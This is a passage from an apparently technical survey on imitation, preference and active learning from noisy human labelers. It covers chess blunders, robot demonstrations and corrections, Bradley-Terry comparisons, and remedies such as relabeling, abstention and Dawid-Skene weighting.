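Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to tell blunders from sound moves in a sample of amateur games with equal numbers of each. It was right 75 per cent of the time using only the difficulty of the position, 55 per cent using only the players' ratings, and 53 per cent using only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not help, partly because the positions varied so much. Many had only one possible blunder, and many others had only one sound move. When the program compared players in the same position, it was right 62 per cent of the time using ratings alone.

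Time pressure mattered mainly in the last ten seconds or so. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, so a slow move was a sign of doubt.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. Anderson and colleagues don't explain these cases, but strong players may have learned a habit that usually works and fails there, which would make the error a bias they share.

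### What the chess results imply for the margin

With more than two possible actions, the margin is the gap in probability between the most common action and the next most common. The chess formula shows that this gap can be a poor measure of how dangerous a position is. Suppose an amateur has 20 legal moves.

| Sound moves | Chance of each sound move | Chance of a blunder | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
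| 1 | 44% | 56% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 9% | 6% | 0 |

When only one move is sound, the player usually blunders, but the errors are spread over the other 19 moves, so the correct move is still the most common. RAVIOLI, an imitation method based on finding the demonstrator's most common action, could identify it with a few dozen questions. When ten moves are sound, the player is nearly always right, yet no number of questions might be enough to establish which of the ten is most common. RAVIOLI's guarantee also counts such a state as a possible lost episode, even though any of the ten moves would do.

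Under the formula, every blunder in a position is equally likely, which makes learning easier. But if one blunder is especially tempting, it can become the most common move, and the learner will copy it.

Chess players' moves are also less reliable when the game is uneven, especially when they are behind. *Daniel Kahneman 1934 2024* (2024), a blog post, reports that the average error, as judged by a strong chess program, was about 0.1 pawns in even positions, 0.2 when the player was 1.1 pawns ahead, and 0.3 when the player was 1.1 pawns behind. Part of the increase probably occurs because weaker players fall behind more often, and losing another pawn may also matter less in a lopsided game.

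### Skilled and unskilled robot operators

Nobody has solved tasks such as picking up a mug the way computers have solved chess endgames. Researchers usually judge demonstrations by how well a robot performs after training on them.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people operate a simulated robot arm by remote control for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows how often the trained robot placed a square nut on a rod.

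| Training demonstrations | Learner without memory | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 200 from experienced and inexperienced operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced ones made the learner without memory worse and the learner with memory better. This is probably because people's actions depend on what they have just been doing as well as on the current state. Two operators' habits look like noise to a learner that receives only the current state, but the recent past helps to tell them apart. If so, these demonstrators violate the usual assumption that errors depend only on the input. However, on the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, the learner with memory did worse when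 it received exact object positions (19.3 per cent, against 29.3 without memory) but much better when it received camera images (67.3 per cent, against 20.0).

Recent work on the same demonstrations suggests that clumsiness does less harm than these figures imply. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, trained a newer kind of learner on selected subsets of the 300 nut-task demonstrations. A robot trained on the shortest 75, of which 60 came from the experienced operators and only 3 from the inexperienced ones, succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for 75 chosen at random. Training on all 300 gave 79.7 per cent, and no selection did significantly better.

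Poor selection could greatly reduce the success rate. A rule that favored unusual movement paths kept 51 demonstrations from inexperienced operators, and the rate fell to 41.7 per cent. The operators' skill can't fully explain such differences, because two other selections, which matched each other in the number of demonstrations from each skill group, had success rates of 47.0 and 58.0 per cent.

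All these demonstrations reached the goal, so a clumsy one is not an error in the way a wrong label is. It may even contain useful examples of recovering from an awkward position. It matters more whether the robot can carry out the strategy it copies. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) used the robot's own successes and failures to identify unreliable strategies in the demonstrations. Removing them raised success by 15 to 35 percentage points. Chen and colleagues note that such strategies can be hard even for people to spot. *CUPID* (2025) also found that demonstrations that looked better sometimes taught a robot brittle strategies.

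A demonstrator may also look inconsistent because she relies on something the learner can't observe. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), people used a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. With a realistic picture of the hand, six novices succeeded in 53.3 per cent of trials and four experts in 90.0 per cent. Another six novices saw only points marking the joints and fingertips, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 73.5 per cent.

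Of the three novice groups, this last group's demonstrations produced the worst robot when it worked from a depth camera's view of the scene (46.3 per cent success), but the best when it also received two points on the mug (57.3 per cent). Each group had only six novices, so individual differences could explain some of this. But the result illustrates that a labeler's apparent noise depends on what the learner's description of x leaves out, which is a general problem with η(x).

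### Corrections from people who are not in control

In DAgger, the demonstrator says what action to take in states that the learner reached on its own. The theory assumes that this is the action the demonstrator would take when in control. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster.

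Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For ordinary training, they then gave 40 more. For DAgger, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and used a mouse to show what it should have done. The robot succeeded about 60 per cent of the time after ordinary demonstrations and 40 per cent after corrections.

Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own controller movements with the mouse. These mouse corrections had a correlation with the original movements of 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, so they accounted for about 36 and 5 per cent of the variation in those movements. The change of device may explain part of the mismatch, but a learner would receive the distorted answers either way.

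Random noise doesn't seem to explain the robot's poorer performance. In simulated grid worlds with an artificial demonstrator, Laskey and colleagues found that a flexible learner did equally well with either method, even when 30 per cent of the labels were random. The human corrections may have been biased, or the robot's mistakes may have led it into states where the right action was harder to learn.

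They also proved that corrections can fail even when the demonstrator never errs. Imagine a path with three forks and a learner that can only follow the rule "always left" or "always right". The demonstrator goes left at every fork, but anyone who has gone right at the first fork should go right at the next two. If a few untypical demonstrations start the learner on "always right", each attempt brings one correction to "left" and two answers of "right", so "right" stays in the majority however many corrections the learner receives. This happens because neither rule matches the demonstrator everywhere. It becomes exponentially less likely as the number of initial demonstrations grows.

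*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) suggests why people demonstrate different actions when they are not in control. A driver normally watches how the car responds and adjusts her steering. If her steering has no effect, she loses this feedback, and if it takes effect only some of the time, the car seems to lag and she may overcorrect. In this "human-gated" version of DAgger, the driver takes over when she judges the situation unsafe and keeps control until she hands it back. The learner trains only on what she does while in control.

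In simulated driving around parked cars, this method learned faster than DAgger and left the road less often. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the program was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels had become worse, but they didn't measure label quality. With the new method, the learner also no longer chooses its questions, so query bounds such as RAVIOLI's don't apply.

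### Corrections from people who take over

People often make mistakes when they take control of a robot to correct it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. They scored each action by how long the robot would need to reach the goal if it acted optimally from then on. Actions during takeovers gave an average of 3.16 times the optimal time, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it started. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. If a learner treated each correction as a label marking the human's action as better than the robot's, the margin would be between 0.04 and 0.40.

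The exact multiples may be inaccurate. A single action followed by perfect ones should rarely triple the remaining time, unless the goal is very close or the robot drops something. The scores also rely on a trained program's estimates of each state's value, which may be poor for states it rarely visited. The finding that corrections are worse than demonstrations is more reliable, since it held for every participant.

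Some apparent errors were different solutions. For example, people might grasp an object from the left when the robot eventually learned to grasp it from the right. People also usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled over the preceding steps, although its current action was about as good at those moments as when they didn't step in.

Other studies treat the quality of corrections as uneven. *ROVE* (2026) does so for remotely operated humanoid robots, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) filters out actions close to takeover because people hesitate or make abrupt adjustments then. People also differ in how readily they step in. In *I3L* (2026), one operator was in control for 34.6 per cent of the first round of training and two others for about 16 per cent.

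Corrections can still greatly improve a robot's performance. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports that two rounds of them raised average progress on folding a box and hanging up a jacket from 7 to 80 per cent. Corrections also do not look like random jitter. For a seven-jointed arm, *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) found that two or three directions of movement accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared size of people's corrections. The corrections were therefore consistent, but a shared bias could produce the same consistency.

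### Choosing the better of two

Judging which of two actions or answers is better is often easier than producing a good one. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard account of such choices, gives each option a single score, or reward. If the better option's reward is higher by Δr, the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δr)), and the margin is tanh(Δr/2).

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Margin |
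|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 |

Errors are therefore most common when options are nearly tied, as in perception experiments. When the reward difference Δr is small, the margin is about Δr/2, so the noise exponent ρ is 1 unless the differences are concentrated near zero or rarely fall there. Boltzmann choice extends the model to many options by making each option's probability proportional to e raised to its reward. On this scale, the chess formula gives a sound move a reward 2.7 units higher than a blunder for amateurs and 4.6 units higher for top players.

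The rate at which two annotators agree is weak evidence of whether the model is right, because the same rate fits very different sets of margins, as it does when people label the same item twice. Agreement on 75 per cent of pairs could mean that the reward difference is about 1.8 on every pair, or that half the pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the other half.

### Where the Bradley-Terry model fails

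*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that people often violate four assumptions behind the model: preferences are transitive, a single reward determines them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and choices are independent, with no differences between annotators.

The third assumption fails when every option is poor. Human raters of computer-made 3D models tended to rank everything below some level of quality as equally bad, according to *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025). Two poor options can therefore have a margin near 0 even when one is much better. A learner that starts with poor attempts would then get its least informative answers at the start, when it has the most to learn.

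How people choose also depends on how similar the options are. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. A single score per chatbot did not fully explain the votes, and the failures were related to the similarity of the answers. When two answers are nearly identical, their one difference is easy to notice, and people can choose more consistently than the model predicts from the scores. If similarity halves the noise in a comparison, a reward difference of 0.4 acts like one of 0.8, and the better answer wins 69 per cent of the time instead of 60. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* also cites a proof that pairwise votes alone can't reveal the full pattern of such relationships between options.

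Length causes a further difficulty when people compare whole sequences of actions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a version of the model that adds up the rewards of all the steps. A difference of 0.01 per step is almost impossible to notice in one step, but over 300 steps it adds up to 3, and the model then predicts that the person will choose correctly 95 per cent of the time. It seems doubtful that someone watching two long videos would be that reliable.

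The chess data contradict Boltzmann choice more directly. The model usually represents greater skill by multiplying all the rewards by a larger number, which makes the best options more likely in every position. But in some positions, stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones.

### Asking for comparisons

In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues adapted the approach of SAGE, their selective sampling method, to comparisons. Each round of their algorithm, AURORA, works as follows.

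1. A situation arrives, and the learner finds all the preference functions in its class that are still plausible given the answers so far.
2. It lists every action that at least one of these functions ranks best.
3. If the list contains only one action, the learner takes it without asking.
4. Otherwise, it picks two actions from the list at random and asks which is better. Once its possible losses have reached a set level, it picks the more promising actions more often.

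If the best action always beats the others by at least Δ on the preference scale, the number of questions is of order 1/Δ², apart from factors for the number of actions and the richness of the class, and it hardly grows with the number of rounds. When rewards run from 0 to 1 and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the labeler picks the better action at most 73 per cent of the time, even when the two rewards are as far apart as possible.

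People's near ties break the condition on Δ. AURORA's more general bound uses T_ε, the number of rounds in which the best two actions are within ε of each other. With other factors set to 1, the bound is T_ε² + 1/ε² questions, and never more than one per round. SAGE has T_ε in place of T_ε². For a million rounds with randomly drawn inputs, the bounds are:

| Noise exponent ρ | SAGE | AURORA |
|---|---|---|
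| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 250 | 1,000 |

At ρ = 1, the value that the Bradley-Terry model suggests, AURORA's guarantee does not ensure any reduction in queries. About 1,000 near ties in a million rounds are enough to make the guarantee useless. The algorithm may make fewer queries in practice, but Sekhari and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

Comparisons can teach a learner to do better than the demonstrator. AURORAE, the version of AURORA for sequences, runs one copy of AURORA for each step. It assumes that the person prefers whichever action would lead to a better result if she carried on as usual afterwards. RAVIOLI copies a driver who always brakes too late, but AURORAE can learn to brake earlier if the driver can tell that braking earlier would have been better. AURORAE loses this advantage if she also misjudges the outcomes.

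### When the learner has the wrong model of preferences

AURORA's guarantee assumes that the learner's function class contains the person's true preference function. It also assumes that every function in the class is transitive and that swapping the two options exactly reverses the preference. An annotator who favors whichever option appears first violates this last assumption, although showing the options in random order restores it on average.

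If the model is wrong, the result can depend on which questions the learner asks. Suppose answer A is answer B with one small mistake corrected. Because the two are otherwise identical, 90 per cent of people prefer A. Answer C is quite different. It beats B 70 per cent of the time and A 61 per cent of the time, so C is the best of the three.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates put A 2.2 units above B, and C only 0.85 above B. A learner that has compared only A with B and B with C will estimate that A is 1.35 units better than C and would beat it 79 per cent of the time. More comparisons of the same pairs will only increase its confidence, and nothing in them will lead it to compare A with C directly. If the learner had compared all three pairs equally often, the model would have ranked the answers by total wins, which would have put C narrowly first.

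AURORA would probably compare A with C at some point, since it picks at random from all the actions it hasn't ruled out. It also doesn't need a single score for each option. Its function class could include functions in which similarity matters, and such a class could contain the preferences in this example because they are transitive. But AURORA usually needs more queries with a richer class. With a class that is too simple, it can stop querying too soon, as SAGE can, and choose the wrong action.

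## Which remedies work against which kinds of error?

The simplest remedy for a noisy labeler is to ask again, which works if each new answer has an independent chance of being right. It doesn't help if the labeler would repeat the mistake, or if everyone else the learner asks would make the same one.

### Repeating the question

Kääriäinen, who brought the coin-flip lower bound into active learning, also adapted binary search to tolerate wrong answers. As Hanneke and Yang describe it, the learner repeats each question until it is confident of the majority answer, then continues as if the labeler never erred. It decides when to stop repeating a question with a test that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, which ends as soon as one answer is far enough ahead of the other.

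Suppose a labeler errs independently on 20 per cent of her answers, and the search has seven steps. If the learner repeats each question a fixed number of times, it needs 13 answers per step, or 91 in all, to keep the chance of any wrong turn below 5 per cent. If it instead repeats each question only until one answer leads by four, it needs about 46 answers in all on average, and the chance of any wrong turn is below 3 per cent.

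Asking about the same input again doesn't help in Hanneke and Yang's model, because a second request returns the same label. Their learner therefore queries different inputs in the same small cell, and it can form these cells without knowing the majority answers.

The same substitution helps when the labeler remembers her earlier answers. Suppose the doctor has fixed wrong opinions about one patient in five, and these errors are unrelated to each other. Asking her five times about a patient with a score of 0.31 gives the same opinion each time, but asking once about each of five patients with scores near 0.31 gives five separate opinions, and the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. Asking about nearby patients does not help in the reversed band from 0.20 to 0.26, because neighbors there share the wrong label.

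### A vote of five people

A learner can also get fresh answers by asking different people. If five people each err independently on 20 per cent of items, their majority vote errs on 5.8 per cent.

Suppose all five labelers are wrong about the same 10 per cent of items and err independently on the rest. To have the same overall error rate of 20 per cent, each must err on 11.1 per cent of the remaining items. The vote is then wrong on all of the shared items and 1.2 per cent of the rest, or 11 per cent of items overall.

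| Voters | Error of the vote, all errors independent | Error of the vote, 10% of items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% |

A project manager who judged the groups by how often their voters agree would prefer the one whose vote is worse. Two people with independent errors give the same yes-or-no answer on 68 per cent of items, while two people with the shared errors do so on 82 per cent.

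Workers in real crowds make some of the same errors. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, workers from the freelance site Upwork sorted 3,000 texts from each of three collections into four or six categories, and could enter 0 if they were unsure.

| Texts | Workers | Average accuracy | Declined to answer | Texts that every worker got wrong |
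|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 10 | 74.1% | 3.4% | 89 |
| Consumer complaints | 10 | 78.6% | 7.9% | 36 |
| Movie plots | 9 | 56.5% | 3.0% | 16 |

On 89 of the news articles, or 3 per cent, all ten workers chose a label different from the official one. If they had erred independently, the chance of this happening on a given article would have been less than one in 100,000. Some of the official labels may be mistaken, and a story about a technology company could reasonably count as either business or science. But voting could not recover the official label for any of these 89 articles, because none of the workers had chosen it.

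### More votes or more items?

Collecting five votes on one item uses four labels that could have gone to new items. At the passive rate given earlier, 1/((1 − 2β)ε), a passive learner with single labels and β = 0.2 needs about 1.7/ε labels. A five-person vote lowers β to 0.058, so the learner needs only 1.1/ε items, but these take 5.7/ε labels. Voting is therefore more than three times as expensive if unlabeled items are free, and it becomes cheaper only if obtaining and preparing an item costs more than about seven labels.

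Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, likewise found that repeated labeling improves the labels and the trained model, but not always, and that it has a considerable advantage when unlabeled items cost something to process. They also found that relabeling only selected items, those whose existing labels leave the answer in doubt or about which the model is uncertain, works better than relabeling every item.

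### Letting the labeler say "don't know"

Near the boundary, even many answers may contain little information, and a labeler who declines to answer can be more useful than one who guesses. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) presents an algorithm that learns from refusals as well as labels. To find a threshold, the algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary.

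1. It asks repeatedly about the points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the interval.
2. If the labeler answers significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm discards the leftmost quarter. It makes the same comparison on the right.
3. It also compares the labels themselves. If −1 clearly outnumbers +1 at the quarter point, the boundary lies further right, and the leftmost quarter can go for that reason.
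4. As soon as one of these tests succeeds, it starts again with the remaining three-quarters.

For the result to be correct, the labeler's chance of answering must never rise as inputs get closer to the boundary, and her answers must be right at least half the time. The large savings also require her chance of answering to fall by at least some fixed proportion whenever an input moves at least a third of the way towards the boundary.

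Suppose a labeler can decline to answer, and both her chance of answering and the margin of her answers equal the input's distance from the boundary. At a distance of 0.01, a learner that relies on labels needs about 10,000 answers to identify the majority, which takes about a million questions because she answers only one in 100. But she answers twice as often at a distance of 0.02, and a few hundred questions are enough to detect that difference.

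More generally, let the labeler's chance of answering be proportional to the distance from the boundary to the power *a*, and her margin to that distance to the power *b*. To locate the boundary to within a distance ε, the learner needs about ε^(−*a*−2*b*) questions if it uses only the labels and about ε^(−*a*) if it uses the refusals, ignoring constants and logarithms. It doesn't need to know *a* or *b*. For smooth boundaries in more dimensions, the algorithm finds a threshold along each of many parallel lines and joins the results, which multiplies the number of questions.

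Refusals don't help locate the boundary if their rate is constant around it. Yan and colleagues give the example of a labeler who declines 68 per cent of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. If the boundary is at 0.3, the learner can't find it by comparing refusal rates and has to rely on the labels she gives. With the same margins as before, it would need about 31,000 questions to locate the boundary to within 0.01.

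These results support telling labelers not to guess. A labeler might be unsure with probability 1 minus an example's distance from the decision boundary. To reach an accuracy of 0.01, the learner then needs on the order of 10,000 questions if she tosses a coin whenever she is unsure, but on the order of 100 if she declines to answer.

### Do people decline where they would err?

The Upwork workers declined to label a text far less often than they mislabeled one. On the movie plots, they declined 3 per cent of the time and gave a wrong label at least 40 per cent. On the news articles, the figures were 3.4 per cent and at least 22 per cent. Even if every refusal prevented a wrong label, most of the errors remained.

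People may be especially unlikely to answer "don't know" when they make an error that most others share. In the study by Prelec and colleagues, those who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right.

Even if a labeler declines exactly as the theory requires, her refusals show only where she is unsure. If the disease begins at a score of 0.50 and the doctor's cut-off is 0.55, her refusals will cluster around 0.55, and the learner will find the wrong boundary sooner. The theory also requires her to be equally hesitant at equal distances on either side of her cut-off. A doctor who is slower to call a patient ill than healthy violates this condition, and the learner may then drift towards the scores at which she hesitates most.

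### Letting the learner decline to predict

The learner can also abstain, leaving some inputs without a prediction. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) count each abstention as slightly less than the expected error of a random guess. A random guess is wrong half the time, so an abstention might count as 0.49 of an error. The learner's error rate, with abstentions counted this way, must come within ε of the error rate of the best rule in the class, which must predict on every input.

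In the earlier coin example, a fifth of all patients had the same score, and the doctor's answers about them were nearly random. If the target excess error is 0.001, those answers could be split 50.25 to 49.75, and the learner would need about 40,000 labels to find out which was more common. If the learner can instead decline to predict for the whole group, and each refusal counts as 0.49 of an error, it needs no labels for these patients. It also does better on them than the best rule that always predicts, because even the more common answer is wrong 49.75% of the time.

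Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy proved that, with the option to decline, the number of labels grows only with the square of log(1/ε), provided that the disagreement coefficient stays bounded, as it does for thresholds. Their result needs no condition on the noise, and no rule in the class has to give the majority answer everywhere. Without the option to decline, if the majority answers don't fit the class, even Massart noise is not enough to guarantee exponential savings for every input distribution. Those savings also require that no two rules in the class differ on more than a fixed number of inputs, which is false for thresholds on a continuous scale.

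The label count also contains the factor 1/*p*², where *p* is the difference between 0.5 and the penalty for declining. At a penalty of 0.49, this factor is 10,000, equal to the agnostic figure given earlier for ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. The option to decline therefore saves labels only at higher accuracy or with a lower penalty. At a penalty of 0.4, the factor is 100.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* provides an algorithm with similar savings that is much easier to run. It calculates a range of plausible values of η(x) for each input. If the price of declining is 0.45, it treats values between 0.45 and 0.55 as near coin flips, and there are three cases:

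- If the range is 0.52 to 0.70, the majority answer is +1, and the learner predicts it without asking.
- If the range is 0.44 to 0.56, the majority answer is unknown and could matter, so the learner asks.
- If the range is 0.47 to 0.54, the learner declines to predict and stops asking.

SAGE would keep asking in the last case. For any budget of B labels above a certain size, there are problems on which every learner of this kind has an excess error of at least order 1/B, while the declining learner still reaches its target. That learner declines only where the labeler's answer really is close to a coin flip, so it rarely declines with a Massart labeler. Like SAGE, its main version assumes the labeler's true probabilities belong to the learner's class. Zhu extended the approach to neural networks.

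The reduction in labels depends on comparing the learner with a rule that must always answer. If the best rule could also decline, the learner would have to work out whether its error on a group was just above or just below the penalty for declining, which would again take on the order of 1/ε² labels.

Letting the learner decline does not correct confident errors. The doctor with a cut-off of 0.55 never hesitates about patients between 0.50 and 0.55, so the learner copies her mistake on those patients and never declines. It would also copy a mistake that every labeler in a group makes.

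Abstaining may limit the damage when biased labels contradict each other. A threshold at 0.20 best fits the labels of the doctor who reverses her answers from 0.20 to 0.36, with a loss of 0.14 against those labels. A rule that abstained between 0.20 and 0.50, with a penalty of 0.49 per abstention, would have a loss of 0.147. The difference is within a target of 0.01, so the guarantee permits this rule but doesn't require it.

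When the learner declines to classify an input, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy suggest sending it to an expert. This helps only if the expert knows more than the labeler, because the labeler would just give another random answer.

### Weighting people by their skill

Majority votes treat every voter as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979 that estimates people's reliability from the labels themselves.

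1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. For each person, estimate how often she gives each answer when the true label is +1 and when it is −1.
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to people who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose one person is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time. If they err independently, a majority vote is wrong on 18 per cent of items, compared with 5 per cent for the best person alone. With the correct weights, the best person's answer outweighs the other two combined, and the error falls to 5 per cent.

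The method measures reliability by agreement with the estimated labels, so shared errors distort its ratings. If three of five doctors use a cut-off of 0.55 and two use the correct 0.50, it will tend to rate the two correct doctors as less reliable.

Sayin, Krivosheev and colleagues (2021), in *A review and experimental analysis of active learning over crowdsourced data*, tested seven ways of choosing questions on eight sets of real crowd labels for yes-or-no tasks. For five of the seven, they compared majority voting with the Dawid–Skene method. They reported the best accuracy that any combination of classifier and selection method achieved on each dataset, using the crowd's labels in place of the classifier's predictions for items the crowd had labeled. The Dawid–Skene method was more accurate on five of the eight datasets, but by at most 1.5 percentage points. It was 2.9 points behind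 on the smallest dataset, where 38 workers had cast only 286 votes. That is fewer than eight each on average, too few to estimate workers' skill well.

Sayin and colleagues recommend the Dawid–Skene method for noisy labels, but their accuracy results show little difference between it and majority voting. Their F1 scores, which combine missed positives and false alarms, favor Dawid–Skene much more. On tweets sorted by whether the author had witnessed a disaster, the best F1 score was 0.86 with Dawid–Skene and 0.40 with majority voting. The accuracies are a safer guide, because the Dawid–Skene F1 scores almost equal the accuracies on the most unbalanced datasets, which would be very unlikely if F1 were defined the same way for both methods.

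The same tests show how noisy labels can hurt an active learner. With majority voting and at most three votes per item, choosing the items the classifier was least certain about beat random choice on seven datasets, by 2.5 to 13.7 points of F1. The exception was the eyewitness tweets, where it scored 22.6 and random choice scored 32.2. When the learner could request unlimited votes on one tweet, its score fell to 7.5. Sayin and colleagues suggest that, without a cap, some methods get stuck on certain items. Few of these tweets were positive and their labels were very noisy, so a learner that selects uncertain items could easily spend its budget on disputed cases.

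### Experts in different areas

A single skill rating per person can hide useful differences. Suppose one doctor errs on 5 per cent of children and 45 per cent of adults, and another does the reverse. If half the patients are children, each doctor errs on 25 per cent overall, so a model with one rating per person would rate them equally. A learner that sends each patient to the doctor who is more accurate for that age group would receive wrong labels only 5 per cent of the time. Several methods try to do this by estimating who is most reliable on each item. Dekel and colleagues extended their selective sampling algorithm to a learner that can choose which teachers to query.

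In tests on the Upwork labels, methods that collected several labels per text tended to do better than methods that looked for the best annotator. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* therefore recommends relabeling. But the evidence is mixed, because on the news articles the two relabeling methods were not significantly better than one of the two best-annotator methods, or than choosing both texts and workers at random.

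The prices in these tests also favored relabeling. The experimenters ranked the workers by accuracy and set prices of 1 to 10 units per label by rank. With 100 units per round, a learner could buy 100 labels from the least accurate worker but only 10 from the most accurate. A smaller price difference could have reversed the result.

### Choosing questions when some labels are wrong

A wrong label can do extra harm by causing the learner to stop sampling part of the data too early. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) addresses this problem in projects with only a few labels per category, where good methods choose typical examples. One such method, ProbCover, picks the image with the largest number of similar images around it, treats all of those as covered, and chooses the next image from elsewhere. If the first image is labeled wrongly, it misrepresents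 its whole neighborhood.

Noise-Aware Active Sampling (NAS) adds a filter that marks labels that look wrong after each batch, and it treats the neighborhoods of those labels as still uncovered. It then requests a label for a different image in the same neighborhood. It never requests a second label for the same image, because Shafir and colleagues expect an annotator to repeat her mistake. This is in effect the same substitution that Hanneke and Yang make.

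The simplest filter trains three linear classifiers on different parts of the labeled data and rejects a label if fewer than half of them agree with it. Another filter measures how far the score for each image's given label exceeds the highest score for any other label early in training. Both use image features that a network has learned without labels, because a few labels per category aren't enough to train a network from scratch.

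Shafir and colleagues tried three kinds of noise:

- In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other category. They tested rates of up to 80 per cent.
- In asymmetric noise, the wrong labels follow the typical confusions of a partly trained network.
- In real noise, the errors come from existing datasets, including CIFAR-100N.

NAS outperformed ProbCover in most tests with symmetric noise. It still did better when both methods had a perfect filter, so the gain doesn't come only from better filtering. The advantage narrowed when both trained on the same number of labels.

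On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, NAS gave only a small gain, and it had to be modified to do so. People's errors tend to cluster on hard kinds of images, and ordinary NAS can waste its budget by repeatedly sampling from such a cluster to find a clean label. The modified version gives suspect neighborhoods less weight as the estimated noise rate rises.

The test that Shafir and colleagues use to show that the errors cluster is weak evidence, though the clustering may be real. They predicted whether each label was correct from the 20 most similar images, with an accuracy of about 65 per cent. They compare this with 50 per cent, but 59.8 per cent of the labels are correct, so always guessing "correct" would score almost 60 per cent. They also measured the 65 per cent on the same images they used to build the classifier.

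On a dataset of a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, the filter's estimate of the noise rate was wrong, and the experimenters had to supply the known rate of 38 per cent. The classifier also did better on this dataset when it trained on all the labels, including the suspect ones.

The filter in NAS, like that of Rehbein and Ruppenhofer, finds labels that conflict with other labels. If annotators call nearly every worm in a neighborhood a snake, the filter is more likely to reject the few correct labels than the wrong ones.

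### Changing the order of the questions

When errors depend on time or order, the obvious remedy is to show each labeler the items in a different random order. If this had been done with the workers who scored translations for Mathur and colleagues, the order effects would have differed between workers and mostly canceled out in the average. Different orders don't remove a drift that affects everyone, such as a growing tendency to answer "no" late in a batch, but they spread it over all the items instead of concentrating it on the last ones.

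An active learner can't shuffle its questions freely, but it can mix them with randomly chosen items. If half the questions are random, the labeler sees a more ordinary mix of cases, and the learner needs at most twice as many labels. The random half also helps measure errors.

### Checking against an outside truth

None of the remedies so far can detect an error that all the labelers make with confidence. To detect such an error, the learner needs the true answer to some questions from another source, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or an official record.

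Detecting that something is wrong takes fewer random checks than measuring the error rate. If the doctor misclassifies 5 per cent of patients, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of her errors. Estimating her error rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475. Higher error rates take fewer checks to detect. The learner that settled on a threshold of 0.20 was wrong about 30 per cent of patients, so nine random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of its errors.

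The checks must be random to give a fair estimate. In that example, three of the seven labels the learner requested (43 per cent) were wrong, although the doctor errs on only 6 per cent of patients. Sayin and colleagues warn that the items an active learner selects are biased towards hard cases and give a distorted picture of its performance.

Correcting a bias can take almost as many checks as learning without the labeler. If the learner can check any patient it chooses, a binary search finds the true threshold to within 0.01 in seven checks. If it already knows that the doctor's cut-off is 0.55 and that the true threshold is within 0.1 of it, five checks are enough. Her labels therefore save only two checks for a rule this simple. They could save far more when the rule is complicated and the bias is simple. Methods that learn to predict where a cheap labeler and an expensive one will differ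 are designed in the hope of that larger saving.

Researchers often don't count the true labels these checks require when they compare methods. In the tests on the Upwork labels, every learner started with 500 correctly labeled texts, and the experimenters used the true labels of another 500 to rate the workers. The learners then received at most 1,000 purchased labels from those workers, so they depended on at least as many true labels as purchased ones. Shafir and colleagues point out that other methods for noisy annotators also assume a set of clean labels or a second labeler who is always right.

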